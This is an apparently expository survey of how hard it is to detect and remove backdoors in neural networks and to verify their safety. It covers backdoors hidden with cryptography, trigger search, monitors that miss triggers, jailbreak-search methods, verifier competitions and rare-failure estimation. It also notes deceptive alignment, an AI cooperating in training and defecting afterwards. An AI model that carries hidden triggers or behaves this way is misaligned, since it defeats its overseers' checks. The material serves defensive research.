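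Backdoors in trained language models can be easier to find than the theorem's worst case, in which only one setting of the trigger may work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, and that words other than the planted ones also set off the harmful behaviour. A search can therefore succeed by finding any phrase that works.

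Other triggers are not fixed phrases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger for one backdoored model is a message that expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise. The paper uses this model to test the idea behind Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner that lets a model generate text freely to see whether it reproduces a trigger memorised in training. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This result comes from a single model, and a scanner that relies on memorised text may do better with a fixed phrase. A bound of k tokens does not capture this kind of trigger, because people can express the same obsession in countless ways. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language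 models, partly because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

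## Typical models and deliberately hidden triggers

The hardness results so far concern worst cases, so a fast algorithm might still work on almost every model that anyone trains. Average-case complexity is the study of how much computation a problem takes when its instances come from a probability distribution. Nobody has a usable mathematical description of the distribution of trained networks, so researchers have instead studied worst-case networks with random noise in their weights, failures on random inputs, and models that an attacker builds to hide a trigger.

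### Random noise in the weights

Hard networks might become easy if their weights change slightly. For example, all units in the cut network from the reachability proofs switch at the same point, and a tiny change to the weights would break this alignment. Smoothed analysis tests whether such changes make a problem easy. An adversary picks the worst network, random noise changes every weight, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. The same method explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice despite its slow worst case.

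Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each weight and constant in a network, rounds the result to a fixed number of binary digits, and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. Soltanalian's theorem is that if a verifier is always right, and its expected running time for every starting network is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ, then NP lies in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third, and most theorists believe that it does not contain NP. The result holds even for σ = 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and networks with one hidden layer whose units have at most three inputs.

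The proof needs the outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to differ by more than noise can change them. In Wurm's 3-SAT network, a satisfiable formula reaches an output of m and an unsatisfiable one may reach m − 1, but small errors in thousands of weights can add up to more than this difference of 1. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be satisfied together or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard.

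The new network's largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. With 600 clauses, this is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 otherwise, so the threshold for "unsafe" can be 190. At σ = 2^−11, Soltanalian's bound on how far the noise can move the output at any input averages at most about 5.4. The gap between the two cases and this bound both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, and the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT by translating the formula into a network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

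This noise is a poor model of training. Training moves all the weights together to fit data and may leave a network with wide safety margins or few unstable units, either of which could make verification easier. The theorem concerns networks that start as worst cases and stay close to them. Soltanalian says the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. The paper is a technical report, and Soltanalian used language models substantially to explore proofs and draft the text.

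### Failures that are common on random inputs

Some searches are provably fast. Suppose a model has 10,000 yes/no features, each independently on with probability one half, and is unsafe when at least 5,064 of them are on. About 10% of inputs are then unsafe, and 99% have at least 4,884 features on. Switching on at most 180 more features is therefore enough to make any input in that 99% unsafe.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that a polynomial-time attack can turn almost any input into one that the classifier gets wrong by changing on the order of √n of its n features. The result holds for any classifier that errs with at least some constant probability, provided the features are independent of one another. The attack doesn't need access to the weights. It only needs to run the model, check an answer and draw random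 inputs.

The attack goes through the features in order. At each one, it estimates the probability of a failure by repeatedly running the model with the earlier features fixed and the remaining ones chosen at random. If some value of the current feature would raise this probability by at least about 1/√n, the attack chooses that value. It also replaces a value that would lower the probability too much, and otherwise leaves the feature unchanged.

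To raise the probability of failure from μ to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

features. For μ = 10% and ρ = 99%, this is about 46,000 of a million features, or 4.6%. With 10,000 features it is about 4,600, far more than the 180 in the example, and with 1,000 features the bound exceeds the number of features and says nothing. It is also useless for the payment model whose three-feature trigger occurs in one request out of a million.

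This result does not conflict with the hardness of finding small triggers. The attack does not look for the smallest change, and a tester can discover a 10% failure rate with a few dozen random inputs anyway. The theorem shows that such failures also lie fairly close to almost every input and that an attacker can reach them quickly. Earlier work had shown that unsafe inputs exist nearby even when failures are much rarer, but gave no fast way to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open how rare a failure can be before a fast attack becomes impossible. They also assume that features are independent, which excludes most real data because neighbouring pixels or words depend on each other.

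### Triggers protected by cryptography

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) replied with a classifier that misclassifies some inputs close to ordinary ones, but those inputs are infeasible to find. The classifier relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and no efficient algorithm can forge one without the secret key.

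Each input in Garg and colleagues' construction consists of a message, a short signature and a public key. The classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if the signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the message therefore needs a new signature. A valid one exists, but finding it by trying every possible signature would take too long. The attacker could also swap in a public key whose secret key they know. To prevent this, the construction encodes the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing the key requires changing many features.

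The signature depends on the message, so the features are not independent and the fast attack does not apply. Garg and colleagues also construct a classifier that always answers. Efficient attackers can almost never make it err, but attackers with unlimited computation can make it wrong about half the time. They also prove that any such difference between efficient and unlimited attackers requires problems in NP that are hard on average, not only in the worst case. It is not yet known whether a practical task such as image recognition can have this kind of protection.

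*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. If the tester can only run the model, the result applies to any model, and the tester cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain training algorithms that use random features.

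*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger of deliberately hidden triggers with a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The detector performs well in every test, but the supplier has a secret key for disguising any fraudulent return, for example by shortening "East" to "E" in the address. The supplier can sell this service to tax evaders.

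The cryptographic construction is a stronger obstacle than the Sigma-2-completeness of trigger detection because it lets an attacker produce hard-to-check networks at will, rather than only showing that some exist. It also depends on a stronger assumption, the existence of secure signatures, which P ≠ NP is not known to imply.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game about a class of models that give yes/no answers, in which the trigger is one complete input.

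1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original model f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender has the full description of the model.

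The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, even one who knows the method.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose that every model in the class answers "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an original model that answers "yes" only at x*, and a backdoored model that answers "yes" only at some other random input. Whether or not the model was backdoored, the defender would receive a model that answers "yes" at one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it answers "no", so the defender could do no better than guess.

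The limit ε applies to how often the two models differ, regardless of how many features trigger the difference. If every feature is independently on half the time, a three-feature trigger works on one input in eight. That rate is too high for these defences to handle, but random testing would find the trigger quickly.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation can win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

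Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the suspect model. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample contains an input on which f and f* differ. If it doesn't, the labels match the original model's, and the best learning method can use them to predict the original's answer on the input in question with an error of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer. With enough repetitions, the defender wins about 98.5% of games.

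The best learning method takes exponential time, but some classes have fast learning methods. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any of its members from random examples with only a small error. Christiano and colleagues use the same voting method to prove that every such class is efficiently defendable.

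Logic circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, even when the original circuit f and the altered circuit f* differ on only one input. A polynomial-time defender can do barely better than guess. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten forms of two programs that behave identically. The original circuit's answers look random, so the altered answer does not stand out, and the obfuscation hides where the attacker changed the circuit. The obstacle is entirely computational, because a defender with unlimited computation would almost always win this game. The result extends to deep ReLU networks, which can encode any circuit.

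Christiano and colleagues give a defence for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. It rejects inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that f and f* differ on at most 2^−60 of all inputs. If x* reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, then at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees differ on all of them. So a + b is at least 60. The defender rejects any input that reaches depth 30 or more. A random input reaches that depth in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 · 2^−30, or about one in a million. If x* does not, then a is below 30, so b is above 30 and the defender catches the trigger.

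Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reaches its answer on one input, without learning a replacement for the model. They also describe a case where a natural version of this defence, a monitor that looks for gates with unusual inputs, fails. A logical formula differs from a simpler one only on the trigger input, but on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the monitor would not flag the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event.

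The paper treats backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training and stops when it recognises that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because the trigger in deceptive alignment is not chosen at random. A defence that relies on learning may reproduce the deceptive behaviour, since learning created that behaviour in the first place. However, developers have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the secret information used to build the model could easily detect the trigger.

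### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The approach builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 58, a user picks a random number, say 91, and has the program compute 37 + 91 = 28 and 58 − 91 = 67, and then 28 + 67 = 95. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum. This works even if the program always fails on 37 + 58, and the user never learns where the faults are.

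For machine-learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues define a secure mitigator as a procedure whose output is nearly the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples. The correct answers must also have a suitable structure, which the defender usually has to assume. The procedure must use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

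One of their methods applies when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. To get a clean answer at a point x*, it runs the suspect model at two random points on a line through x* and extends the straight line through the two answers back to x*. If the model gives 7 at distance 2 from x* and 10 at distance 3, the clean answer at x* is 1, whatever the model outputs there. The method repeats this and takes the median. Each point is uniformly distributed over the region, so an attacker who has corrupted the model only near x* gains little. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages a model's answers near the input, fails against such an attacker.

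The number of model runs does not grow with the number of inputs n, but the method can multiply small errors by a factor proportional to n. For example, if the two answers were 7.1 and 9.9, the result would be 1.5 instead of 1. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, with an error factor of about (nd²)^d.

Another method builds an entire clean model when the features are yes/no. It applies when the correct answers are close to a combination of a few strong patterns, each set by whether an odd or even number of features in some group are on. Shallow decision trees are functions of this kind. The method queries the suspect model to find the patterns, then estimates their strengths from trusted data. A backdoor that affects few inputs cannot add or remove a strong pattern, so the final model does not depend on how the attacker chose those inputs.

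For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, while the standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. But the suspect model must be extremely accurate. With 1,000 features, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on fewer than three inputs in 100 million. The method also requires uniformly random inputs, unlike real payment requests or tax returns.

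Some such restriction is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a suspect model takes about as much data as training a new one, because the model's answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others. Their positive results are compatible with the impossibility result for circuits, partly because those circuits' answers look random. The goals also differ, since the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has to work out the original model's answer at the trigger, while a mitigator only has to give an answer that the attacker did not choose and that is right on average.

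Little is known about models that fall between simple functions and arbitrary circuits. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute lists two open questions: when defence against backdoors is possible, and whether some natural class of models is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate, because these are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption. The institute also asks what happens if a model is a small circuit that calls other functions nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the existing proofs that backdoors are hard to detect may not apply to such models.

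## What verifiers and test campaigns can establish

Verification that is hard in the worst case can still be fast for many of the networks people build. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either finds an unsafe input or proves that none exists. The most successful complete verifiers combine bound propagation, which computes a limit on the output for a whole region of inputs at once, with branch and bound, which splits the region whenever that limit is too loose.

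### Branch and bound

The two-unit network from the reachability section computes y = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1.5) for x between 0 and 3. Suppose outputs of at least 0.6 are unsafe. The highest output is 0.5, at x = 1.5, but the verifier has to establish this.

1. Compute a range for the sum entering each unit. The sum for h₁ lies between −1 and 2, and the sum for h₂ between −1.5 and 1.5, so both units are unstable.
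2. Bound each unstable unit with a straight line, as Fast-Lin does. On this region, h₁ is at most (2/3)x, and h₂ is at least a(x − 1.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. So y is at most (2/3)x − 2a(x − 1.5).
3. Choose the slope that gives the best limit. With a = 0 the limit on y is 2, with a = ½ it is 1.5, and with a = ⅓ it is 1.
4. If the limit is still too high, pick an unstable unit and treat its two states as separate branches. If h₂ is inactive, x is at most 1.5, so y equals h₁ and is at most 0.5. If h₂ is active, x is at least 1.5, so h₁ is active too, and y = 2 − x is again at most 0.5.
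5. Close every branch whose limit is below the threshold, and split the others again.

Both branches close here, so the network is safe. The proof took two branches instead of the four needed to try every activation pattern. If outputs of at least 0.4 were unsafe, neither branch would close, and running the network at x = 1.5 would show that this input is unsafe. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they compute any bounds, because a single unsafe input is enough to prove the network unsafe.

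In the worst case, the verifier has to split every unit and solve one linear program for each of the 2^r patterns. It saves work only by closing branches early. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on such bounds can make "stupid mistakes" because the bounds are too loose, but work well in practice.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region of permitted inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Time limits averaged 141 seconds and ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, usually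 with one graphics processor.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (93.8%), proving safety in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It had also won in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems instead of 24, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 solved problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

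The table shows seven of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
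| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The overall share depends heavily on the mix of problems. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the problems, and without that set the winner's share is 90.9%. Some contributors also removed problems that were too easy. The 93.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network.

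The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify here too. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem, although that network is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to vary, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly. Transformers also multiply together values that depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate ReLU units.

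The 3-SAT networks closely resemble those in the hardness proofs. Their designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and added a second output that rules out inputs between the values for true and false. Four tools solved all 100 problems, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem. This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, because the formulas were fairly small and random, not the hardest of their size.

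Exact verification reached its limits on other networks. For one set of problems, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%. It ran out of time on 14% of problems for one of the wider networks, compared with 7% for the narrower version. Networks trained to be easier to verify can also have low accuracy. The two trained to withstand the largest pixel changes classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly.

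### Errors in the verifiers

A proof of safety is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main track, the judges counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. Agate's count was high partly because a late bug corrupted the unsafe inputs it reported.

The judges can check a claimed violation by running the network, but they usually have no independent way to check a claim of safety, so they accept it unless another tool finds a valid violation. One tool, ACT, declared all 200 vision-transformer problems safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 safe. That may be a real advance, but the designers of this problem set had removed most images for which an attack had found an unsafe input, so a program that always answered "safe" might have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues include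 the designers' warning that the set may not expose faulty verifiers.

They list independently checkable proofs of safety as a longer-term goal. Because verification is coNP-complete, some of these proofs will probably be extremely long.

Rounding can also make an input very close to the threshold unsafe in one calculation and safe in another, because many verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact, while a computer rounds every step. The 2026 rules require a reported input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the model's output for that input misses the unsafe range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not count the result against tools that answered "safe".

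### How far this is from language models

Kimi K2, an openly published language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Those transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The transformers classify about 60% of test images correctly.

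The claims would also have to be much broader. A typical competition problem is to determine whether a slight change to one image can alter the network's answer. An equivalent claim for a chat model would cover every text of up to thousands of tokens. The model's unsafe outputs would be long texts or actions, and nobody has a simple list of inequalities that defines them.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language-model safety. They address tasks such as recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier checks all lists within a box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved 418 boxes safe and found a wrongly classified point in the other 662, although such a point need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs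 cover only the small classifier and do not apply to new paraphrases that land outside the box.

### Searching the responses to one prompt

A narrower question may be feasible to answer for large language models. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines the jailbreak oracle problem. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model produce responses its safety training should prevent. In this problem, the prompt is fixed and the search covers the model's possible responses.

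A language model usually picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many responses. The problem is to decide whether the model gives some harmful response with at least a given probability. An instance consists of a model, a prompt, a decoding strategy (the rule for picking tokens), a judge that labels responses as harmful or not, and the probability threshold.

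A fixed threshold would not work, because every long response has a tiny probability. Lin and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall with the response's length n:

threshold(n) = ε · L(n),

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens when the model writes a response at random, and the tester chooses ε.

Suppose, for simplicity, that at every step the model picks a usual token with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.1. For 20 tokens, L(20) is 0.82^20, or about 0.019. If ε is 0.01, a response passes the threshold only if it contains at most two unusual tokens, which leaves 211 of 1,048,576 responses. The threshold therefore limits the search as the size bound k does, with unusual tokens as the elements. It helps less with longer responses. With 200 tokens and the same ε, up to ten tokens may be unusual, and more than 2 × 10^16 responses pass.

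Real models choose among more tokens. Lin and colleagues calculate that ten options per step give 10^20 responses of 20 tokens. Their program, BOA, first samples responses in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores partial responses in order of a score that estimates how likely each is to become harmful, and drops any whose own probability falls below the threshold. It stops when it finds a harmful response or runs out of candidates or time.

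Most of the adversarial prompts tested had a non-negligible probability of producing a harmful response, and in many cases that response was likely enough to occur in ordinary use. Small changes to the decoding settings could make a model much more vulnerable. Tests that check only the most likely response can therefore miss failures that users will encounter.

If the program checks every response above the threshold without finding a harmful one, it proves that the judge labels none of them harmful. If time runs out first, the result is only provisional. Even a complete search covers only one prompt and one decoding strategy, and its reliability depends on how accurate the judge is.

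### The rule of three

Most safety testing consists of running a model on many inputs and counting failures. Suppose that N independent tests produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

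The bound is weak for systems that handle a lot of traffic. If a payment model passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day for a bank that handles a million requests a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and an attacker breaks this assumption. Suppose the code QX7 always triggers unsafe behaviour and appears in one ordinary request in ten million. A tester who runs a million ordinary requests will probably see nothing wrong, but an attacker who knows the code can put it in every request and make every one fail. More tests on ordinary traffic lower the bound for ordinary traffic, but not for the attacker's requests.

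### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center has looked for ways to estimate failure rates far below 3/N. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* addresses how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when inputs come from a known distribution, even if random samples would almost never show that property.

Importance sampling tests a rare event more often than it occurs in reality, then weights the results to correct for this. In the payment example, each of the three features is on in 1% of requests. A tester can generate requests in which each is on half the time, so that one in eight fails. Each failure is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, because such requests are that much rarer in reality. On average, the estimate is 0.000008/8, which is the true rate of one in a million. With 1,000 tests, the estimate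 is usually within about 10% of that rate.

This works because the tester knew which three features to change. Switching on all 1,000 features half the time would make the weights so uneven that the estimate would be useless. ARC's methods therefore use gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One method treats each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

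Another approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the target output, so it doesn't need to find a failing input. ARC's best version splits each recorded set of values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 recorded inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This version assumes the two parts are independent, which may be wrong for the rare cases that matter.

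ARC tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and on eight input distributions. The rare event was the model predicting a particular next token, with a true probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,536 model runs. If the event never occurred in that many random tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000, which is higher than any of the true probabilities.

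Both importance-sampling methods outperformed activation extrapolation. The method that treats positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the random walk was better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. A simple method that fits a bell curve to the model's scores was barely better than always giving the same estimate. ARC adjusted all the estimates with fitted constants before evaluating them, because many of the raw estimates were zero.

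These experiments are far from a test of a deployed model, because the input tokens were independent of each other and the output was a single token. The results are also estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. In Wurm's 3-SAT network, a method that could always distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of 2^−n would decide whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable.

ARC is nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because the probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when no one can find an example of it. ARC describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often that hash occurs. ARC suggests choosing a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, so that the estimate would also cover inputs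 an attacker might use. The estimate would then have to be extremely precise, because five tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 form a particular phrase with a probability of about 3 × 10^−24.

### When random tests cover every small trigger

Some small triggers are easy to find by random testing. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features and fails whenever five of them have particular values, whatever the other 995 are. If a tester sets every feature by a coin flip, each test has a 1 in 32 chance of triggering the failure. After 146 tests, the tester has at least a 99% chance of having found it.

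A tester may also want to cover every possible trigger of this kind. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five features and 32 ways to set each, which gives 264 trillion patterns. After N random tests, the expected number of patterns that have not occurred is

2.64 × 10^14 · (31/32)^N.

Each test covers 8.25 trillion five-feature patterns, one for each set of five features. The expected number of patterns that have not yet occurred falls below one at N = 1,046 tests, so after 1,050 tests nearly every pattern is likely to have occurred. After 1,191 tests, the chance that even one is missing is at most 1%.

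The opposite case is a model that fails only if five particular features change and all the others keep their base values. Only one input is unsafe, so each safe run rules out only one set. A tester who has tried all but one of the 8.25 trillion sets still can't be sure that no trigger exists. Finding the trigger takes about 4.1 trillion runs on average.

| Size of trigger | Random tests if other features don't matter | Runs if all others must keep their base values |
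|---|---|---|
| 3 | 158 | 166 million |
| 5 | 1,046 | 8.25 trillion |
| 10 | about 62,000 | 2.63 × 10^23 |

The middle column gives the number of tests after which the expected number of missing patterns falls below one. This number of tests grows roughly in proportion to 2^k but only slowly with the number of features. For k = 5, doubling the features from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 109 tests. In the favourable case, random testing is therefore a fixed-parameter algorithm that doesn't need access to the weights.

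The last column doesn't rest on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. It holds for every tester who can only run the model and sees only "safe" or "unsafe", however much computation they have. Access to the weights can remove the difficulty entirely. If every base value is "off", one ReLU unit can implement this model:

max(0, s − u − 4),

where s is the number of the five trigger features that are on and u is the number of other features that are on. The output is 1 for the unsafe input and 0 for every other. Anyone who reads the weights sees five positive ones and 995 negative ones, and has found the trigger.

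Many models will fall between these extremes. Suppose that 20 particular features suppress the failure if they change from their base values, and the remaining 975 have no effect. If the tester decides whether to change each feature by flipping a coin, only one test in 33.5 million triggers the failure. If the tester changes each feature with a probability of 20%, the rate rises to about one in 270,000. The tester doesn't know how many features suppress the failure, but can use several rates of change in the same campaign.

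### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which, for every choice of t features, every combination of their values occurs at least once. For three yes/no features and t = 2, four of the eight possible inputs are enough, such as 000, 011, 101 and 110. In the example above, nearly all sets of 1,191 coin-flip tests are covering arrays of strength 5. A carefully constructed array can often be smaller, but strength 5 always takes at least 32 tests.

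The method is useful if real failures depend on few factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that most failures in the ordinary software they examined depended on one or two factors, and none on more than six. This supports testing combinations of up to six factors in comparable software. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, whose units can combine thousands of inputs, and it provides little evidence about triggers that an attacker designs to need more factors than a tester will cover.

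Covering arrays suit an AI system's settings better than its text inputs. Suppose an assistant has ten settings, such as language, tool permissions and decoding strategy, with four options each. There are 1,048,576 configurations, but 102 random ones are likely to include nearly every pair of options. Lin and colleagues' finding about decoding settings is a reason to include those settings in the tests. Even at strength 2, an array for text must contain every pair of tokens at every two positions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires at least 2.5 billion tests.

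Add-on skills for AI agents seem well suited to testing many combinations at once, because each skill is either installed or not. Wang, Qian and colleagues examined 651 skills in pairs. If a tester installed a random half of these skills on each test agent, 43 agents would be enough to leave, on average, fewer than one pair never installed together. But each agent would have about 325 skills, and the others might hide the effect of a dangerous pair.

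## Arguments from computational hardness to limits on AI safety

Some writers use hardness results to argue that nobody will ever be able to show that an advanced AI system is safe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes this argument at length. The part that concerns computation has five steps:

1. Highly capable systems can represent very complicated functions, including any logical formula.
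2. A system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input.
3. Deciding whether a system is safe in this sense is coNP-complete, so no fast verifier can handle every case unless P = NP.
4. As systems become more capable, their failures can do more damage, so the failure rate that society will accept falls towards zero.
5. The systems that most need verification are therefore the ones that nobody can verify.

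Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept a risk they can't measure, or find safety methods that don't rely on verification.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao's theorem in support of a weaker conclusion, that a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use is unlikely. Großmann adds that worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The hardness theorems support the weaker conclusion, but Yao's does so only with several further assumptions.

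### What the error threshold means

Yao proves step 3 in essentially the same way as the result for ReLU networks, by turning a formula with m yes/no variables into a system that is unsafe exactly on the inputs that make the formula false.

Yao also claims that verification remains coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". The theorem covers tolerances below 2^−m, where the failure rate is the fraction of the 2^m possible inputs that are unsafe. A single unsafe input gives a failure rate of 2^−m, so a tolerance below that still requires perfect safety.

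According to Yao, high-stakes uses need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, which is too low to verify for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem implies nothing of the kind, because its threshold falls as the input gets longer:

| Input bits m | Possible inputs | Failure rate with one unsafe input | Does the theorem cover a tolerance of 10^−9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^−3 | yes |
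| 29 | 537 million | 1.9 × 10^−9 | yes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 9.3 × 10^−10 | no |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | no |

Wherever the theorem covers this tolerance, a tester can try every input. At a thousand runs per second, testing 537 million inputs takes about six days. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the theorem does not apply to prompts of two or more tokens.

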